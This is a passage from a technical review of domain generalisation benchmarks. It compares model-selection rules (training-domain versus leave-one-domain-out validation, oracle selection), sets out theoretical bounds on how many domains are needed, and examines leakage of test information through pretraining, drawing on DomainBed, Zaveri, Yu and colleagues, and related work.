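| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 83.0 | 84.4 | +1.4 |
| Test-domain selection (oracle) | 86.7 | 88.0 | +1.3 |

The oracle's lead over training-domain validation grew from 1.2 points to 2.8. This 1.6-point increase has a standard error of about 0.6, based on the published error bars, so it is unlikely to be chance variation between the two runs. Leave-one-domain-out validation also improved, but its scores are noisier, and the improvement is only about 1.5 times its standard error.

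Luck alone could explain the oracle's improvement. Going from 20 candidates to 100 raises the expected maximum by about 0.64 standard deviations, or 1.3 points if the standard deviation is two points. But the settings also differ in quality. A particular learning rate may consistently work better on paintings, and a larger search is more likely to find it. The oracle's accuracy on art rose from 86.5% to 89.3%, while its accuracy on sketches stayed at 82.7%.

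Oracle selection cannot separate these two causes because each setting is trained only once. Luck in the choice of test images matters less, since DomainBed's oracle selection uses different images from those used for the reported accuracy. A researcher could separate the two causes by retraining the winning settings with new seeds. Whatever gain disappeared would have been luck, and the rest would be real for that domain, though still found using its labels.

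Zaveri's results suggest that both luck and better settings matter. He tried 64 settings on each domain of VLCS and OfficeHome, averaging each over two seeds, and the best setting beat the median by 2.8 to 9.5 points. If seeds caused as much variation there as on his other two datasets, luck alone would produce a lead of about two to four points. The larger leads must then partly reflect better settings.

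### What learning theory says about the number of domains

A small number of domains makes it hard to learn as well as to measure. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, bound the average error on new domains, assuming that nature draws the training domains independently from some fixed distribution over domains. Let $\hat L(f)$ be the average training loss of model $f$ and $L(f)$ its expected loss on a new domain, both measured on a scale from 0 to 1. For $n$ training domains with $m$ examples each, they prove that

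$$L(f) \le \hat L(f) + 2\mathcal R_{mn} + 2\mathcal R_n + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2mn}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for every model in the class at once, with probability at least $1-2\delta$. The two $\mathcal R$ terms are Rademacher complexities, which measure how well the class of models can fit random noise, on $mn$ examples and on $n$ examples. The square roots allow for chance in which examples and which domains the researcher happened to get.

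More images per domain shrink the first square root but leave the second untouched. With $\delta = 0.05$, which gives 90% confidence, and three training domains of 2,500 images each, the term for sampling examples is only 0.05. These are the values of the term for sampling domains:

| Training domains | Domain-sampling term |
|---|---|
| 3 (PACS) | 2.35 |
| 5 (DomainNet) | 1.82 |
| 16 | 1.02 |
| 17 | 0.99 |
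| 100 | 0.41 |
| 1,660 | 0.10 |

The loss can never exceed 1, so a bound above 1 rules nothing out. With fewer than 17 training domains, this term alone pushes the bound above 1. Keeping the term to one percentage point or less would take about 166,000 domains.

Seventeen domains would not be enough to make the whole bound useful. If a network can produce any combination of 0 and 1 losses on the training examples, both Rademacher complexities equal one half, and their two terms add 2 to the bound. A network large enough to memorise its training set comes close to this.

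A model trained on three domains can still do well on a new one when the bound is vacuous, as ERM does on PACS, where it scores 85.5%. The bound has to hold for every distribution over domains, including ones where new domains have little in common with the training domains, and real domains may be much more alike. The theory therefore cannot explain ERM's good result or guarantee that it will carry over to a fifth style of picture.

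The bound does not favour any method over ERM either, because its two sampling terms are the same for every method. Li, Gouk and Hospedales also bound the gap between ERM and the best model in its class, and for typical model classes this bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{mn} + 1/\sqrt{n}$. They argue that a method can claim a theoretical advantage over ERM only if it improves on this rate or uses a class of models that provably extrapolates to new domains.

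A model with good average accuracy over new domains may still do badly in the one where it is deployed. Li, Gouk and Hospedales use an inequality that holds for any distribution of accuracies to show that, with 90% probability, a new domain's accuracy is no more than three standard deviations below the average. If ERM's four PACS scores gave the true mean and standard deviation, this lower bound would be only about 61%.

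In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) seek a classifier whose error stays below a threshold $\tau$ on almost every new domain, which is a stricter goal than a low average error. They assume that some classifier in the class has an error comfortably below $\tau$ on all domains. The number of domains needed depends on the domain shattering dimension, $d$, which is the size of the largest set of domains that can be shattered. A set is shattered if, for every way of splitting it into two groups, some classifier in the class does well on all the domains in one group and badly on all those in the other.

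For instance, a class of classifiers shatters two hospitals if it contains one classifier that works at both, one that works at neither, one that works only at the first, and one that works only at the second. In that case, we can't infer from good results at one hospital whether a classifier works at the other. If $d$ is small, we can infer much more about the remaining domains from results on a few.

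With $n$ training domains, Dwork and colleagues prove that the share of new domains on which the error exceeds $\tau$ is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{d \log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

They also prove a nearly matching lower bound, for a slightly larger family of domains and a stricter threshold. The number of domains therefore has to grow roughly in proportion to $d$ and inversely with the share of failures one accepts. If $d$ were 10 and a tenth of new domains could fail, one would need on the order of 100 domains. The theorem can't give a number for the benchmarks, because it doesn't specify the constants and nobody knows $d$ for a large image network on PACS. Dwork and colleagues show that $d$ is 1 in the most favourable case, where all domains are sufficiently alike.

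Their upper bound applies to a method that minimises the error on the worst training domain, as Group DRO tries to do, but not to ERM. Suppose one classifier is wrong 30% of the time on every domain, and another is perfect on half the domains and wrong 50% of the time on the rest. ERM selects the second classifier because its average error is only 25%, even though its error exceeds a threshold of 30% on half of all domains. Leave-one-domain-out evaluation would also rank it higher, because the usual score is an average.

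Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, restate a 2024 bound by Gouk and colleagues in which the term for chance depends only on the total number of examples, $mn$. The restated bound cannot hold in general. Suppose one fixed classifier, whose Rademacher complexity is zero, is always right on half of all domains and always wrong on the other half. If three training domains are drawn at random, there is a one in eight chance that the classifier is right on all three. Its training error is then zero and its expected error on a new domain is 50%, however many images each domain has. At 95% confidence, the restated bound would allow this at most one time in twenty.

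Wang and colleagues derive a bound with a separate term for the sampling of domains. This term depends on how close the domains are to a common reference distribution and on the curvature of the feature space. The bound gains precision by assuming more about the domains, but a researcher with only three domains can hardly check those assumptions.

*Rural Readiness* (2026) considers a harder case, in which an adversary chooses the domains instead of drawing them at random. It proves lower bounds on the total number of training examples needed. These hold even when the classifier that works on all the training domains also works on the new one.

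Adding training domains can make results worse. When Nguyen and colleagues added domains under a fixed training budget, test accuracy first rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to overly strong invariance constraints.

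## Does validation on held-out training domains choose better models?

On the evidence so far, validation on held-out training domains does not reliably choose better models. In DomainBed, training-domain validation gave better final models on average than leave-one-domain-out validation for all fourteen methods. Li, Gouk and Hospedales found the opposite with linear classifiers and argue that leave-one-domain-out validation is the better rule in general. Among the datasets that both studies used, the two rules differ most on PACS and TerraIncognita, but in opposite directions. In more recent tests, Zaveri found no dependable advantage for held-out domains.

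### DomainBed's evidence for training-domain validation

The table below uses the scores Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published for both rules. The lead is the accuracy under training-domain validation minus the accuracy under leave-one-domain-out validation, averaged over the fourteen methods.

| Dataset | Mean lead of training-domain validation (points) | Methods for which it was ahead / level / behind |
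|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 14.7 | 14 / 0 / 0 |
| Rotated MNIST | 0.8 | 13 / 1 / 0 |
| VLCS | 0.4 | 9 / 2 / 3 |
| PACS | 2.5 | 14 / 0 / 0 |
| OfficeHome | 1.1 | 12 / 1 / 1 |
| TerraIncognita | 2.6 | 11 / 0 / 3 |
| DomainNet | 0.2 | 11 / 3 / 0 |

The lead averages 3.2 points across all seven datasets, ranging from 2.1 for Group DRO to 5.0 for VREx. About two thirds of it comes from Coloured MNIST, where holding out a training domain fails for reasons specific to that dataset. On the other six datasets, the lead averages 1.3 points.

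These results are less conclusive than they look, because the fourteen methods share the same few test domains and many of them can behave like ERM. For ERM alone, training-domain validation leads by an average of 1.5 points on the six other datasets, with a 95% interval of −0.4 to +3.4 if each dataset counts as one observation. It was also ahead for all nine methods in the first preprint, but on the same seven datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not conclude that it is the right rule, since the oracle scores higher and a better rule may exist.

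### The case for holding out domains

Li, Gouk and Hospedales argue that accuracy on new images from known domains overestimates accuracy on new domains. If all domains come from one population, accuracy on a held-out training domain is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on new domains.

An overestimate can change the ranking of settings only if it is larger for some settings than for others. Suppose a simple model scores 90% on known domains and 75% on new ones, while a more flexible model scores 93% and 72%. Training-domain validation then picks the flexible model, even though the simple one does better on new domains. The generalisation bound described earlier gives a reason to expect this pattern, since a flexible model can overfit the training domains as well as the training images. Li, Gouk and Hospedales therefore predict that the best model for new domains is simpler than the best model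 for known ones.

They tested this with linear support vector machines, whose complexity a single setting controls. They extracted features with DINO, a family of image networks pretrained without labels, and left those networks unchanged. For Rotated MNIST they used raw pixels. The classifier's weights $w$ minimise

$$\frac{C}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(f_w(x_i),y_i)+\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples. A small $C$ means strong regularisation. They tried 21 values, from $2^{-10}$ to $2^{10}$. This problem has no random initialisation and no bad local minima, so the scores contain much less training noise than those of a deep network.

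In a first experiment, they looked up the best $C$ using test labels. On every dataset, the best value for a new domain was lower than the best value for known domains. That supports the prediction about complexity, but a usable rule has to find the lower value without those labels. They then compared the two fair rules, which they call domain-wise and instance-wise validation:

| Dataset | Features | Leave-one-domain-out validation (%) | Training-domain validation (%) | Difference (points) | How many times larger $C$ was under training-domain validation |
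|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | pixels | 71.6 | 71.2 | +0.4 | 6 |
| PACS | larger DINO | 74.3 | 70.6 | +3.7 | 27 |
| VLCS | larger DINO | 80.4 | 80.5 | −0.1 | 1.2 |
| OfficeHome | larger DINO | 73.6 | 73.1 | +0.5 | 3 |
| SVIRO | larger DINO | 97.2 | 95.3 | +1.9 | 100 |
| TerraIncognita | larger DINO | 45.4 | 38.8 | +6.6 | 250 |
| PACS | smaller DINO | 73.0 | 71.6 | +1.4 | 19 |
| VLCS | smaller DINO | 80.4 | 80.6 | −0.2 | 2 |
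| OfficeHome | smaller DINO | 72.2 | 72.3 | −0.1 | 3 |
| SVIRO | smaller DINO | 94.5 | 91.3 | +3.2 | 950 |
| TerraIncognita | smaller DINO | 37.1 | 33.1 | +4.0 | 130 |

Leave-one-domain-out validation gave higher accuracy in eight of eleven comparisons and was at most 0.2 points behind in the others. It clearly helped only where the two selection rules chose very different values of $C$. Where the values were within a factor of about six of each other, the accuracies differed by no more than half a point.

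Li, Gouk and Hospedales overstate this result when they call it decisive. Across Rotated MNIST and the five datasets with the larger network, the average gain is 2.2 points, with a 95% interval that includes zero (−0.5 to +4.9). On PACS with the smaller network, the whole gain came from photos (+9.0 points), and the other three domains got worse.

The results for individual cameras in TerraIncognita also narrow the disagreement with DomainBed. In the linear experiments, holding out domains helped on three cameras but lowered accuracy by about three points on the fourth, L100, with either network. L100 also accounts for most of ERM's loss on this dataset under leave-one-domain-out validation in DomainBed, so the two studies differ only on the other three cameras.

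### Do other methods work by controlling complexity?

Li, Gouk and Hospedales also propose that DomainBed's results are uneven because augmentation, penalties and special optimisers mostly help or hurt by making the model simpler or more complex. A method would then look good whenever its hyperparameter search found a suitable complexity, whether or not the method worked as its designers intended.

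The evidence comes from small networks. They trained two-layer networks on fixed ResNet-18 features using eight methods (ERM, CORAL, mixup, MMD, RSC, VREx, IRM and SD, another regularisation method), with five random settings each. After training, they measured complexity as

$$\lVert V\rVert_F\,\big(\lVert U-U^0\rVert_F+\lVert U^0\rVert_2\big),$$

where $U$ and $V$ are the weights of the first and second layers and $U^0$ is the first layer before training. The subscript $F$ marks the square root of the summed squares, and the subscript 2 marks the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The measure grows as training moves the first layer away from its starting point.

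They plotted accuracy on new domains against complexity, and the results were consistent with a familiar curve in which both very simple and very complex models do worse. They also saved an ERM model every 300 steps, up to step 15,000. Over a similar range of complexity, these checkpoints covered about the same range of accuracy as the eight methods, about six points on PACS.

This makes the explanation plausible, but the experimenters did not set complexity directly, and a learning rate that produces a complex network may also harm it in other ways. A stronger test would check whether methods still differ at equal complexity. The experimenters also did not measure complexity in DomainBed's ResNet-50 networks, so applying the explanation to those results is an extrapolation. They say it is hard to determine how penalties such as CORAL's affect complexity.

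### What changed in the final version

The paper's final version, from 2024, has an additional author and a new title, *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*. In it, Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022) drop the experiments behind the dispute, which compared the two validation rules and plotted accuracy against complexity. They neither retract the earlier claims nor continue to defend them.

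Instead, they bound how far any algorithm must fall short of the best model in its class on the hardest problem. They also bound ERM's shortfall, as the early version did. The two bounds shrink at the same rate in all three settings they study, so no algorithm can do substantially better than ERM in the worst case. The new version also assumes that the relation between image and label is the same in every domain, whereas the early one allowed it to change. Wang and colleagues restate one of the new version's results, a high-probability bound, and the counterexample given earlier applies to it. The comparison with ERM rests on a separate bound on the average, which the counterexample does not affect.

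The advice to regularise heavily still applies only when we know nothing except that this relation is stable. If every domain contains the same kinds of images in different proportions, and some model in the class labels them all correctly, then a single domain can provide enough data. In that case, the priority is choosing a suitable class of models.

In the one remaining experiment, which is small, Gouk and colleagues placed MNIST digits at 1,369 positions in a larger image and treated each position as a domain, sometimes rotating the digits as well. They trained on 1,000 domains, chose checkpoints on another 169 and tested on the remaining 200. A convolutional network whose output does not depend on the digit's position needed few training domains when rotations were rare, while a network without that property needed many more. Unlike PACS, which has only four domains, this setup is ideal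 for validation on held-out domains, because the average over 169 domains is precise and the final model loses no training domain.

### Why the two studies can disagree

With three training domains, each inner model in leave-one-domain-out validation trains on only two. Its score is an unbiased estimate for a model trained on two domains, but the researcher then uses the chosen setting to train on three. According to Li, Gouk and Hospedales' own theory, training on fewer domains requires stronger regularisation, so the chosen setting may regularise the final model too strongly. Zaveri adds that the amount and mixture of training data also change. The mismatch is smaller on SVIRO, where the inner models train on eight domains and the final one on nine.

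The scores are also noisy. Suppose one setting is better than another by $\delta$ points on average over new domains, but this difference varies between domains with standard deviation $\tau$, and each training run adds independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $k$ training domains, the estimated difference has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2+2\sigma^2}{k}}.$$

With $\delta = 1$, $\tau = \sigma = 2$ and $k = 3$, this is two points, and the rule picks the better setting about 69% of the time. Without training noise, which is nearly the case for the linear classifiers, the figure rises to 81%. With the noise, it would take nine training domains to reach 81%. A real search is harder because it has to pick the best of 20 settings instead of the better of two.

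Li, Gouk and Hospedales blame DomainBed's coarse search. It draws 20 combinations of four hyperparameters for ERM, while they tried 21 values of one hyperparameter. The larger ERM search on PACS partly supports their explanation. Going from 20 to 100 combinations reduced the lead of training-domain validation from 2.5 points to 0.8, but the change was within the noise and training-domain validation stayed ahead.

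Zaveri tested a better search more directly. He compared random search with particle swarm optimisation, which moves its later candidates towards the best ones found so far, and gave each method 100 candidate settings. The swarm found higher validation scores under both selection rules. If a coarse search were hiding the benefit of held-out domains, the swarm should have helped the held-out rule more than the other rule. On PACS it did, by 0.4 points, but the 95% interval runs from −1.7 to +2.3. On product reviews, the extra benefit was only 0.06 points.

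The range of candidates may matter more than their number. The linear experiments included models with almost no regularisation, and training-domain validation often chose them. On Rotated MNIST, it picked the largest $C$ on the grid, which gives the weakest regularisation, for five of the six test domains. If accuracy on known domains barely changes as regularisation weakens, tiny differences in accuracy can lead to an extreme choice. DomainBed's deep networks start from pretrained weights and train within a narrower range of settings, so fewer of its candidates may fail badly on new domains. Holding out a domain would then prevent few bad choices and still add noise. Neither study tested this explanation.

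### Zaveri's tests

Zaveri's results on VLCS and OfficeHome come closest to a direct comparison of the two rules on deep networks. He trained the last block of a ResNet-18 with 64 settings for each test domain and measured how far each rule's choice fell below the best of the 64. The average shortfall was 0.9 points for training-domain validation and 2.1 points for leave-one-domain-out validation.

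Leave-one-domain-out scores nevertheless ranked the whole set of candidates better on OfficeHome, where their rank correlation with test accuracy was 0.98, compared with 0.94 for training-domain validation. On VLCS they ranked the candidates worse, with a correlation of 0.67 compared with 0.81. A high correlation may mostly reflect how well a rule separates bad settings from good ones, but the final result depends on which of the best few it picks.

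Zaveri then designed a rule that uses both kinds of validation. It keeps the 16 settings with the best training-domain validation scores, then picks the one with the highest value of

$$\text{mean} - \text{standard deviation}$$

of its accuracies on the held-out training domains. The subtraction penalises settings that do well on some domains and badly on others. As described earlier, he fixed this rule before testing it on TerraIncognita and SVIRO, where its overall gain was close to zero. It gained 0.44 points on TerraIncognita and lost 0.25 on SVIRO. All 14 of its choices scored better on the held-out training domains than the settings chosen by training-domain validation, but only five did better on the test domain.

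Li, Gouk and Hospedales found clear gains from holding out domains on these two datasets, among others, so those gains do not seem to carry over automatically to deeper networks. The comparison is indirect because Zaveri's rule could only reorder a shortlist and he trained his networks for only 200 steps, which itself limits overfitting.

An earlier experiment in the same paper selected models by giving equal weight to their average and lowest held-out accuracy. With the swarm search, this rule brought no measurable improvement over training-domain validation, despite the extra training runs. It did 0.12 points worse on PACS (interval −1.03 to +0.83) and 0.34 points worse on product reviews (interval −0.65 to −0.05).

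Across the 14 choices, Zaveri found that the combined rule won five times and lost three when it picked a setting ranked second to eighth by training-domain validation, and lost all six times when it picked a lower-ranked one. This suggests using held-out domains only to decide between settings that are nearly tied, but he noticed the pattern after seeing the test results, so it needs a fresh test. He also compared nine variants, including the original rule, and none met his criteria for further testing. When he chose the best variant on three datasets and applied it to the fourth, it lost 0.4 points on average.

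### Other rules that need no test data

Researchers can also set aside one domain solely for validation. *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024), a survey, warns that the results then depend heavily on which domain is chosen. In experiments with artificial shortcuts, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* gives the validation domain a shortcut whose strength lies between those in the training and test domains. Such a domain should be informative, but choosing it requires knowing roughly how the test domain will differ.

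Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, propose a selection criterion for methods that match features across domains. They prove that a model cannot minimise both classification error and the discrepancy between domains at the same time. Selecting by classification error alone therefore works against the training objective, so their criterion also includes the discrepancy. They report that it works on several datasets. Any criterion of this kind requires a choice about how much accuracy to give up for a given reduction in discrepancy.

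Another proposal, which Zaveri cites, is a 2023 method by Lu and colleagues that uses mixup to help build the validation images. Researchers can also average the weights of several checkpoints from one run, which makes the choice of a single checkpoint less important.

### Selecting with unlabelled test data

A researcher who has unlabelled images from the test domain can try to estimate accuracy there. *SIMSHIFT* (2025), a benchmark for neural networks that stand in for physical simulations, uses importance-weighted validation. This method weights each labelled validation example by how much more common its input is in the test domain:

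$$\mathbb{E}_{te}[\ell(f(x),y)] = \mathbb{E}_{tr}\!\left[\frac{p_{te}(x)}{p_{tr}(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\right].$$

Suppose 90% of the validation photographs show daytime scenes and 10% show night scenes, but the test domain is half and half. One model scores 90% on daytime scenes and 50% on night scenes, and another scores 80% and 75%. On the unweighted validation photographs, the first model leads by 86.0% to 79.5%. Weighting daytime photographs by 0.56 and night photographs by 5 matches the test domain's mix. The second model then leads by 77.5% to 70.0%, which is the correct order for the test domain.

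The formula requires the relation between input and label to be the same in both domains, which rules out Coloured MNIST. It also requires validation examples that resemble every kind of test image, so weighting photographs differently cannot show how well a model recognises sketches.

Recent methods make other assumptions. *Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift* (2025) deals with changes in class proportions and picks the model predicted to do best on one batch of unlabelled data. *Goal-Oriented Influence-Maximizing Data Acquisition for Learning and Optimization* (2026) scores settings by their estimated influence on the expected loss in the target domain. It found better settings than standard Bayesian optimisation in an experiment where the target data contained only some of the classes.

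All three approaches use test inputs before choosing the model, which changes the problem from domain generalisation to a form of domain adaptation. That is reasonable for a hospital that can collect unlabelled scans before it installs a system. But a gain obtained this way is evidence for a new training method only if the ERM baseline was also selected using the unlabelled data.

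## Can the test domain still leak in through pretraining and repeated use?

The test domain can still leak in through pretraining and repeated use, although resemblance to the pretraining data is a leak only for some purposes. A fair selection rule keeps test labels out of a single hyperparameter search. It can't undo what a network learnt from similar labelled images during pretraining, or stop researchers from favouring search ranges and methods that did well in earlier tests.

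### Training only the last layer

Most of the deep networks compared so far started from weights trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. VLCS and TerraIncognita consist entirely of photographs, and PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet each have at least one photographic domain. To see how much accuracy comes from pretraining, Yu and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 in two ways. Fine-tuning updates the whole network, while linear probing freezes the pretrained features and trains only the last layer. They used ERM and training-domain validation for both:

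| Dataset | Last layer only (%) | Whole network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | 67.9 | 65.5 |
| VLCS | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| NICO++ | 74.1 | 76.1 |
| DomainNet | 32.6 | 41.5 |
| TerraIncognita | 37.6 | 48.1 |
| PACS | 67.3 | 85.3 |

On OfficeHome, leaving the ImageNet features alone gained 2.4 points, slightly more than CORAL's lead over ERM on that dataset in DomainBed. On PACS it lost 18 points. Yu and colleagues then measured how far each domain is from ImageNet with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the mean and covariance of a network's features on two sets of images:

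| Test domain | FID from ImageNet | Last layer only minus whole network (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome, real photographs | 57.0 | +4.0 |
| OfficeHome, art | 62.2 | +2.9 |
| OfficeHome, product | 78.3 | +3.8 |
| OfficeHome, clipart | 92.3 | −0.8 |
| PACS, photo | 103.8 | +0.3 |
| PACS, art | 128.1 | −14.3 |
| PACS, cartoon | 148.5 | −26.6 |
| PACS, sketch | 209.7 | −31.2 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.95, so the frozen features do relatively better on domains closer to ImageNet. But FID is a rough measure of visual style. It places the PACS photographs further from ImageNet than OfficeHome's art is, probably because PACS's seven classes cover far fewer subjects.

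Yu and colleagues interpret this pattern as evidence that ImageNet leaks information about the test domain. The pattern may also arise because fine-tuning damages pretrained features that were already good. Yu and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Kumar and colleagues that this can happen when the test distribution differs strongly from the training one. Both explanations imply that accuracy on photographs depends heavily on ImageNet, but the second doesn't require ImageNet to contain anything specific to the test domain.

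The proposed remedy is self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns from the ImageNet images without their labels. With MoCo-v2, one such method, linear probing (training only the last layer) falls to 43.4% on OfficeHome, while fine-tuning reaches 57.3%, so frozen features lose their advantage. When the labels were kept and only the network changed, both a smaller ResNet-18 and a larger vision transformer (ViT) still did better with linear probing.

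This result is weaker evidence of a leak than it looks. Linear probing needs features that already separate the classes, which pretraining without labels is not designed to produce. With SimCLR-v2, another self-supervised method, linear probing scores only 25.5% on PACS and 7.5% on OfficeHome. A last layer trained on such features would do worse than fine-tuning whether or not the pretraining images resembled the test domain.

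### One setting for several test domains

The other proposal from Yu and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is to test each trained model on several domains. An oracle can then no longer pick one setting for photographs and another for sketches. If $T_d(c)$ is the accuracy of setting $c$ on test domain $d$, then for any $D$ domains

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d}\max_c T_d(c)\;\ge\;\max_c \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d} T_d(c).$$

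The left side is the best result the oracle can reach with a separate setting for each domain, and the right side is the best it can reach with one setting for all domains. The two are equal only if a single setting is best on every domain.

To measure the difference, Yu and colleagues split the six domains of DomainNet and of NICO++ into two groups of three, trained on one group and tested on the other. They then compared oracle selection with training-domain validation, letting the oracle choose by its average accuracy on one, two or three test domains:

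| Test domains | Oracle's advantage, one domain (points) | Two domains | Three domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| DomainNet: quickdraw, real, sketch | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clipart, infograph, painting | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

In DomainNet's first group, the setting that the oracle chooses for all three domains scores 62.5% on real photographs, compared with 60.8% under training-domain validation, but it scores 0.3 points lower on quick drawings. An oracle that chooses a setting separately for each domain beats training-domain validation on both.

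Averaging over more domains also reduces the effect of chance. If all settings were equally good and their scores differed only by independent noise, going from one test domain to three would cut the oracle's advantage by 42%. The reductions in the table are 42%, 79%, 35% and 38%, so chance could account for much of the effect. In either case, the remedy is only partial and leaves fewer domains for training. It is also impractical for PACS, OfficeHome and VLCS, where holding out three of the four domains would leave only one to train on.

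### How much the new leaderboards change

Yu and colleagues reran ten methods from self-supervised weights, on a ResNet-50 and on a ViT. They held out two domains at a time on DomainNet and NICO++, and one at a time on the datasets with four domains. The next table gives average accuracy over five datasets, with each method's rank in brackets:

| Method | Old leaderboard, ResNet-50 (%) | Self-supervised ResNet-50 (%) | Self-supervised ViT (%) |
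|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 72.9 (1) | 69.0 (1) | 73.8 (1) |
| CORAL | 70.9 (2) | 67.8 (3) | 71.9 (3) |
| Fishr | 70.2 (3) | 65.4 (8) | 71.8 (6) |
| SagNet | 70.2 (4) | 65.2 (9) | 71.2 (9) |
| Mixup | 69.6 (5) | 66.3 (4) | 71.9 (4) |
| ERM | 69.6 (6) | 65.7 (6) | 71.8 (5) |
| RSC | 69.0 (7) | 67.9 (2) | 72.0 (2) |
| Group DRO | 67.6 (8) | 64.9 (10) | 71.3 (8) |
| IRM | 67.5 (9) | 65.5 (7) | 71.6 (7) |
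| MMD | 65.8 (10) | 65.9 (5) | 67.0 (10) |

SWAD, which averages a network's weights over part of a training run, ranks first in all three lists. RSC rises from seventh to second in both new lists, while Fishr falls from third to eighth in one and sixth in the other. Yu and colleagues conclude that the current protocol may rank methods wrongly.

Many of these changes in rank come from score differences too small to mean much. With the ViT, eight of the ten methods lie within 0.8 points of each other. RSC is second because it beats ERM by a point on PACS, but the two are within 0.2 points on the other four datasets. Fishr trails ERM by only 0.02 points. Yu and colleagues also give two OfficeHome scores for SagNet with the self-supervised ResNet-50, 59.2% in the main table and 61.2% in the appendix. The higher figure matches the scores for the four domains and would move SagNet from ninth to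 seventh.

The old and new scores also come from different protocols. The old scores for Fishr and SWAD come from the papers that proposed them, and most of the others come from DomainBed's published results. For the new runs, Yu and colleagues tried 10 hyperparameter settings instead of DomainBed's 20, ran one search instead of three, and trained on DomainNet for 15,000 steps instead of 5,000.

MMD's five-place rise with the self-supervised ResNet-50 is weak evidence about the effect of pretraining. The rise comes almost entirely from DomainNet, where MMD's score goes from 23.4% to 39.3%. Yu and colleagues had lowered the search range for its penalty weight by a factor of ten, because the training loss would not fall otherwise. On the other four datasets, MMD was already within 0.4 points of ERM on average.

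RSC's improvement on the self-supervised ResNet-50 is better supported, because RSC beats ERM on all five datasets, by 1.2 to 3.1 points. Treating each dataset as one observation gives an average lead of 2.1 points, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 3.2.

NICO++ allows a cleaner comparison, because Yu and colleagues ran every method on it themselves. They also trained networks on it from scratch. These are the leads over ERM, in points:

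| Starting weights | ERM accuracy (%) | Mixup | RSC | CORAL | Fishr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ResNet-50) | 49.1 | +9.7 | +1.1 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Self-supervised ResNet-50 | 71.1 | +2.2 | +3.1 | +2.6 | −0.1 |
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 77.5 | +1.4 | +0.6 | +1.8 | +0.9 |
| Self-supervised ViT | 79.6 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

Mixup's lead falls from almost ten points to almost nothing as the starting network improves, plausibly because large-scale pretraining already provides what mixup would otherwise add. CORAL, by contrast, helps only when training starts from pretrained ResNet weights, perhaps because matching features across domains is of little use until the features are informative. The supervised runs followed the old protocol, with one held-out domain instead of two, but that difference is unlikely to explain an eight-point change in mixup's lead.

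Yu and colleagues argue that self-supervised weights can stand in for training from scratch. Across the ten methods, the ranking from scratch correlates at 0.58 with the self-supervised ResNet-50 ranking, 0.60 with the ViT ranking and 0.26 with the supervised one. With only ten methods, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so none of the three is significant. The ranking from scratch also covers only DomainNet and NICO++, because the other datasets are too small to train on without pretraining.

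### Leakage or legitimate knowledge?

This is arguably leakage, because the benchmark should measure what a method learns from the training domains. If the network could already recognise objects in photographs, a high score on photographs shows little about what it learnt from sketches and paintings. A method can then outscore ERM simply by changing the pretrained features less.

However, every method in the comparison starts from the same weights, so ERM has the same information from pretraining as the other methods. This is not true of test labels when only one method is tuned on them. Pretrained networks are also available in practice, and someone who needs to identify animals at a new camera site has no reason to discard one that has already been trained on images of animals.

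Both positions are reasonable because they concern different claims. A score from a pretrained network is fair evidence of how well the whole system will work on similar images, but poor evidence that an invariance penalty led the network to learn features that are stable across the training domains. Yu and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend the strongest available pretrained weights when the aim is accuracy, and weights with less leakage when the aim is to compare methods.

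*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach to fair comparison, freezing the pretrained network for all methods so that differences in accuracy must come from the training objective. Its own method leads recent baselines by an average of about 2.1 points on PACS, 4.2 on VLCS and 3.1 on OfficeHome. The lead disappears when a ResNet-18 is fully fine-tuned and tested on PACS photographs, where the new method scores 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. The paper attributes this to the similarity between those photographs and ImageNet. That is plausible, but photographs are the easiest domain, so this test cannot show whether the gains on art or sketches would remain after full fine-tuning.

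### Splitting test images by what the pretrained model knows

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, keep realistic pretraining and divide the test images instead. They use CLIP, a type of model that learns from images with captions and turns both into lists of numbers, called embeddings. An image and a text that belong together should get similar embeddings. For an image $I$ and a text $T$ such as "a photo of a dog", with the correct class filled in, the alignment score is the cosine similarity

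$$s(I,T)=\frac{\langle f_I(I),\,f_T(T)\rangle}{\lVert f_I(I)\rVert\,\lVert f_T(T)\rVert},$$

where $f_I$ and $f_T$ are the image and text embeddings before any fine-tuning.

Teterwak and colleagues call images with scores of at least 0.21 "in-pretraining" and those with lower scores "out-of-pretraining". They chose 0.21 by eye, as the point where accuracy starts to rise sharply. They discard images scoring below 0.15, where many labels were wrong, and above 0.4, where the image often contains the written class name. The lower cut-off removes 12.4% of VLCS and 7.6% of DomainNet.

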